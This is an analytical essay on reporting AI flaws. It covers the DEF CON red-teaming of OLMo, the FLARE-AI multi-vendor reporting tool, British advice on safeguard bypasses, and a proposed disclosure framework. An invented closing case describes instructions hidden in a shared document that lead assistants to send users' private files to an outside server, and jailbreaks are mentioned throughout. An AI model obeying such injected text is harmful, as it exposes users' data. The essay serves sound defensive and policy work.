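*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people at the DEF CON conference in August 2024 spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, judged the 200 reports they submitted. Each report had to show that a problem mattered, that the evidence supported it, and that it contradicted the model card. The testing software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures.

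Each report needed something like a small peer review, but the panel had about five minutes per report if it worked eight-hour days. It therefore did quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the hacker had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic problem, and one bad answer could be due to chance.

The rewards then added to the panel's work. The panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures, to keep participants from getting discouraged. It received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that it stopped paying the $50 award for them at the end of the first day.

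The small awards did keep some people going. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single jailbreaks, but after several conversations with its members he won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The other $350 of his $2,350 total probably came from seven of the small awards. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early money and the later, stricter standard. This is the panel's account of one participant, but it is a fairly clear example of direct contact improving a researcher's evidence.

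The event paid out $7,400 of its $10,000. After the bonus, the payout covered at most twelve $500 awards, so no more than about 6% of the reports could have earned one.

Some reports led to changes. A participant with a background in policy research got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong, and the panel amended the model card to rule out that use. The amendment warns users but doesn't stop the model from giving the advice. While processing reports, the panel also found that the event's setup was more permissive than expected. When the safety filter caught a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. Participants couldn't see this, so some were unknowingly testing the connection between the filter and OLMo more than OLMo itself.

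#### One form for many vendors

FLARE-AI is a tool for sending one report to many organizations. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The existing forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, which catalogs attacks on AI systems.

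Eight of the 12 systems had a process for sharing reports with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Only three systems let reporters stay anonymous. That count may now be too high, because it includes Anthropic's HackerOne form from July 2025. Anthropic has since closed its unpaid program, and HackerOne now checks identities for paid programs.

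A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the authorities and accepts nothing further, since possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. EchoLeak would presumably have been a vulnerability, because an attacker could have used it but apparently nobody had. A chatbot that might give dangerous medical advice but hasn't yet hurt anyone would be a hazard.

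The type of report determines which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the user was. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave these other details to a free-text box.

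The tool then suggests recipients based on the affected products and the type of flaw, and the reporter chooses among them. It produces a machine-readable file that a vendor could load into its own tracking system. Reporters who would rather handle the matter alone can download the file without sending it to anyone.

Delivery is the least finished part. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a public demo of a reporting tool on July 1, when the tool could deliver reports to only a few organizations. For the rest, a reporter gets the file and a list of places to send it. That could still save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling out forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more.

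Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether it increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. Even if it does all three, vendors still have to repair the flaws.

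#### British advice on safeguard bypasses

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explore how far cybersecurity methods can help with attacks that get past a model's safeguards. They treat programs that pay for such bypasses separately from programs that only accept reports. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that their advice draws on the institute's safeguard evaluations and its experience judging a contest in attacking AI agents.

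The agencies want developers to have mature security and disclosure processes before they invite reports, because developers without them may mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a program should define what success looks like, start only after the developer has dealt with the weaknesses its own reviews found, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. The DEF CON panel learned the importance of defining success when it had to rewrite its criteria during the event.

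The agencies leave several difficult questions open: what incentives participants need, how public a program should be, how companies should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where the model will be used.

### The parts of a framework

No group has proposed all nine of the following parts together. The combination is a synthesis, as are the details described as additions.

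#### One intake for all flaws

A researcher reporting a flaw may have to choose among several addresses at one company, or may find no address at all. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of AI vendors, and many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Under a better framework, each vendor would accept reports of every kind of flaw at one address and forward them internally. Longpre and Appel ask for programs with a similarly broad scope, and *Policy Pulse* advises vendors to decide how they will take in AI findings before the volume of reports forces them to.

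That volume is also the main reason to hesitate. Open submission attracts careless reports, and the DEF CON panel was struggling after one day. It would help if vendors read every report but paid for only some kinds. curl's experience after it stopped paying modestly supports this.

A broad intake also requires vendors to say what their models are for. McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show a model has violated its intended purpose if the developer never stated one. OLMo's model card claimed support for all common uses, so almost any failure could count as a flaw. They would prefer developers to list both approved and prohibited uses.

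#### Triage by people who can reproduce model behavior

GitHub initially closed Guan's report, and a Bugcrowd reviewer closed Uzonyi's, partly because they couldn't reproduce the flaws. The DEF CON panel could avoid some of these mistakes because it had a complete log and had language-model researchers and legal experts on hand. The British agencies' unique IDs would give other triagers part of such a log.

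The framework could also automate the first test of a reported flaw. Software would replay the attack a set number of times on the version the researcher used, and a person would examine the results. Vendors would need to keep old versions and their settings available, because a flaw that disappears after an update may come back in the next one.

Software can't judge whether an answer about chemistry or foreign law is dangerous. McGregor and colleagues say they could review every report partly because the participants had similar backgrounds, and they expect public programs to receive more varied reports. They suggest that a vendor unable to judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is honest, but vendors could also use it to avoid responsibility. A disclaimer about medical advice costs less than hiring doctors to review reports,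 and many people will ask for medical advice anyway.

#### Severity by harm, reliability and reach

Vendors grade the flaws in their own products, often by criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a grading rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and the published statistics would have to include the decision.

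A better framework would grade a flaw's harm, reliability and reach separately. Harm is the damage one successful attack does, reliability is how often the attack works, and reach is how many products and people it affects. FLARE-AI reports already have fields for severity, prevalence and affected systems, but the tool doesn't combine them into a grade.

It seems better to let harm set a flaw's grade and let reliability and reach move it by one step at most. Multiplying the three would give bad results. Suppose harm runs from 1 to 10. A trick that makes assistants insult their users (harm 1) in 90% of attempts at three vendors would score 1 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon (harm 10) in 5% of attempts at one vendor would score 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5.

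Someone still has to judge the harm, and experts will disagree. It is also hard to estimate how many people a flaw affects when other companies have built the model into their products without saying so. Amazon, Microsoft and Google collaborated on Anthropic's framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which suggests that agreement is possible. But a scale for cyberattacks won't help much with flaws that produce bad medical advice.

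#### Pay for new attack classes and for retesting

The $50 awards at DEF CON showed that paying for each example brings in many examples. McGregor and colleagues recommend organizing programs around systematic failures and giving single examples limited recognition. Microsoft's bounty for new Windows attack techniques is a small, earlier precedent for this approach.

A better framework would also pay finders for retests, since checking a fix is extra work. Woolslayer argues in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that AI products need continuous validation because their models, guardrails and connections to other software keep changing after launch. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells testing, but the reappearance of Rehberger's file-theft method in Claude Cowork supports the argument. A vendor could pay the finder a fixed fee to repeat the attack after the fix and again after the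 next major update.

Defining a new attack class is harder. A vendor could count an attack as new if it still works after the fix for the previous one. This test is easy to apply, but it makes narrow fixes expensive. Anthropic blocked only the command that Guan had used, for example, so any other command that did the same job would have counted as new. Researchers would have a reason to report one command and save the next until after the fix. A panel that decides what is new could prevent this, but it would need time and expertise, and researchers would dispute its decisions.

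#### Response times

A researcher who receives only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI, doesn't know whether to wait or warn the public. A framework could combine CISA's deadline of two or three business days for first contact with tianpan.co's deadline for reducing the harm, and add one for deciding whether the report is valid.

There is little evidence that such deadlines get AI flaws fixed sooner, and a target for quick decisions could make triage worse. Rehberger's report about Claude's file uploads was closed after an hour, which would meet almost any deadline, but the decision was wrong. Adding an appeal with its own short deadline would help. If the appeal succeeds, the vendor's time to repair the flaw should count from the original report, so that the vendor doesn't gain extra weeks by wrongly rejecting it.

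Uniform deadlines would also be unfair to small projects. A company with a security department can promise to answer a report within three days, but a volunteer who has three hours a week for the project often can't.

#### Notice to every affected vendor

Longpre and Appel's coordination center and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would both warn every affected company about a shared flaw. The clearinghouse would notify relevant government bodies at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already brokered a private information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

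CERT/CC's work on Trojan Source shows that a neutral coordinator can handle disclosure for software flaws, but FLARE-AI has not yet shown this for AI flaws.

If each recipient has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 6% for three recipients, 22% for twelve and 45% for thirty. To limit this risk, the framework could add a step in which the coordinator tests likely products and sends the full method only to vendors whose products fail. The others would receive a short notice without the method.

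FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers. A coordinator that runs tests and tracks repairs would have to store reports, so it would need much stronger security than a web form.

#### A publication rule

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow the confidentiality terms of the weapons-related bounties, which at Anthropic cover even resolved flaws. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or at the end of a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected labs about the flaws.

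A better framework would also set a fixed date for a public notice, whether or not every vendor had fixed the flaw by then. The notice would state that the flaw exists, which products have it and what users can do. The working method for exploiting the flaw would be published later, and only if users needed it to protect themselves or the fix had reached most of them. Methods for getting weapon instructions from a model could stay secret indefinitely.

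Attackers may be able to work out the method from a general description. Rowe reports that Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, says generative AI can quickly turn published demonstrations of an attack into practical tools. Jailbreaks may not even require a demonstration. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave (their article doesn't say which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A public notice could send more people looking for these jailbreaks, though secrecy offers little protection if they are that easy to find.

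#### Safe harbor

Longpre and Appel list the lack of legal protection as one barrier that keeps researchers from reporting flaws, but they don't estimate how many more would report if they were protected. McGregor and colleagues want independent testers protected even when a vendor has no formal program. In its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), HackerOne also asks the British government for robust protections, as well as formal disclosure mechanisms and testing with incentives, both of which it sells.

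A safe harbor written for AI should let testers repeat an attack enough times to measure its success rate, using their own accounts and planted data. It should also protect those accounts from closure while a report is open. Older safe harbors don't mention either protection.

This protection could also help people who aren't researchers. A vendor that sees an account asking for instructions to make a nerve agent can't easily tell a tester from someone who wants to make one, and it would be reckless to wait for a report before acting. For the most dangerous subjects, testers may have to register in advance. That would exclude some of the anonymous researchers whom Longpre and Appel want to protect.

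#### Published program statistics

Outsiders can't currently compare how well vendors handle jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long the developer took to fix them. It would also be useful to publish the number of rejected reports, the share of appeals that succeeded, the hours of review for each valid report, and the share of fixes that failed a retest. Outsiders could then see both how much work a program takes and what it achieves, which they can't learn from acceptance counts alone.

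Published figures can also reward bad behavior, since a vendor could improve its numbers by narrowing its program's scope or discouraging difficult researchers. Publishing rejections would make some of this visible. Readers would still have to interpret the figures carefully, because a model may have many reported jailbreaks due to weak safeguards or because its maker invites skilled people to test it. Small programs should probably publish their counts with a delay, because even a count can help attackers. If a biology bounty reports one unrepaired universal jailbreak, for example, attackers learn that one exists.

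### One flaw at three vendors

Suppose an independent researcher, Dana, finds that instructions hidden in a shared document make AI assistants send the user's private files to an outside server. With small changes, the attack works on assistants from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The people, companies, dates and results are invented, but each company's rule resembles a real one.

| Vendor | Successes in 50 attempts | Rule for such reports | Similar to |
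|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 15 (30%) | Accepts attacks that work at least half the time | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
| Birch | 30 (60%) | Excludes prompt injection by name, but pays for leaks of a victim's data | Google's AI program |
| Cedar | 22 (44%) | Excludes model issues and sends them to a safety mailbox | SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) bounty |

#### Through today's channels

1. **Day 1.** Dana writes three separate reports, each with different required details. She titles Birch's report "Private files sent to outside server" and leaves "prompt injection" out of the title.
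2. **Day 4.** Alder closes her report because 30% is below its threshold.
3. **Day 6.** Birch accepts the report as a data leak. Cedar's mailbox has sent an automated reply, and Dana can't tell whether anyone has read her message.
4. **Day 40.** Birch limits the addresses its assistant can contact and pays her $15,000. It doesn't warn Alder or Cedar.
5. **Day 90.** Dana has to decide alone whether to publish. If she does, attackers may use the method against Alder's and Cedar's customers. If she doesn't, those customers won't know they are at risk.

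Only one of the three vendors has fixed the flaw. If an attacker sends the document to ten Alder users and all their assistants read it, the attacker can still expect about three successes. Dana could try again at Alder by improving the attack until it works more than half the time. Alder's rule would then have encouraged her to build a more dangerous version of a flaw the company already knew about.

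#### Through the framework

1. **Day 1.** Dana files one report with the logs of all 150 attempts and sends it to the three vendors' intakes and a coordinator.
2. **Day 3.** The coordinator replies and replays the attack with planted files. It gets similar success rates on the three products. It also tests four other assistants, which resist the attack, and sends their makers a short notice without the method.
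3. **Day 7.** The coordinator grades the harm as high, because the attack steals private files. The flaw affects three vendors, which raises the grade one step to critical. Alder's 30% success rate doesn't affect whether the report is valid.
4. **Day 20.** Alder and Birch have restricted outside connections. Cedar calls the behavior expected and closes the report. Dana appeals, and an independent reviewer agrees with her. Cedar's leadership overrules the reviewer, and the decision goes into the published statistics.
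5. **Day 45.** Dana receives a fee to retest both fixes. Birch's assistant resists all 300 attempts. If the attack still worked 1% of the time, a result like that would occur only about 5% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. At Alder, a reworded version works nine times in 300, so Alder continues repairing the flaw.
6. **Day 70.** Alder's second fix passes the same test. Alder and Birch share the cost of one $30,000 award for the attack class, so Dana gains nothing by splitting it into several reports.
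7. **Day 90.** The coordinator publishes a notice. It lists the fixed versions from Alder and Birch and advises Cedar's customers to keep their assistant away from documents that strangers have shared. Dana can discuss the flaw and how each company responded, but she withholds the hidden text.

Two vendors have fixed the flaw instead of one. Alder could have achieved most of that improvement without a coordinator by dropping its 50% threshold. The coordinator mainly helps by finding out which other products are safe and making sure the decision about publication isn't left to Dana.

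The framework doesn't get the flaw at Cedar fixed, because the coordinator can't order a repair. Cedar's careful customers can use the coordinator's notice to protect themselves, but it also shows attackers which of the three products is still vulnerable. Customers who never read the notice may be worse off than if the coordinator had published nothing.
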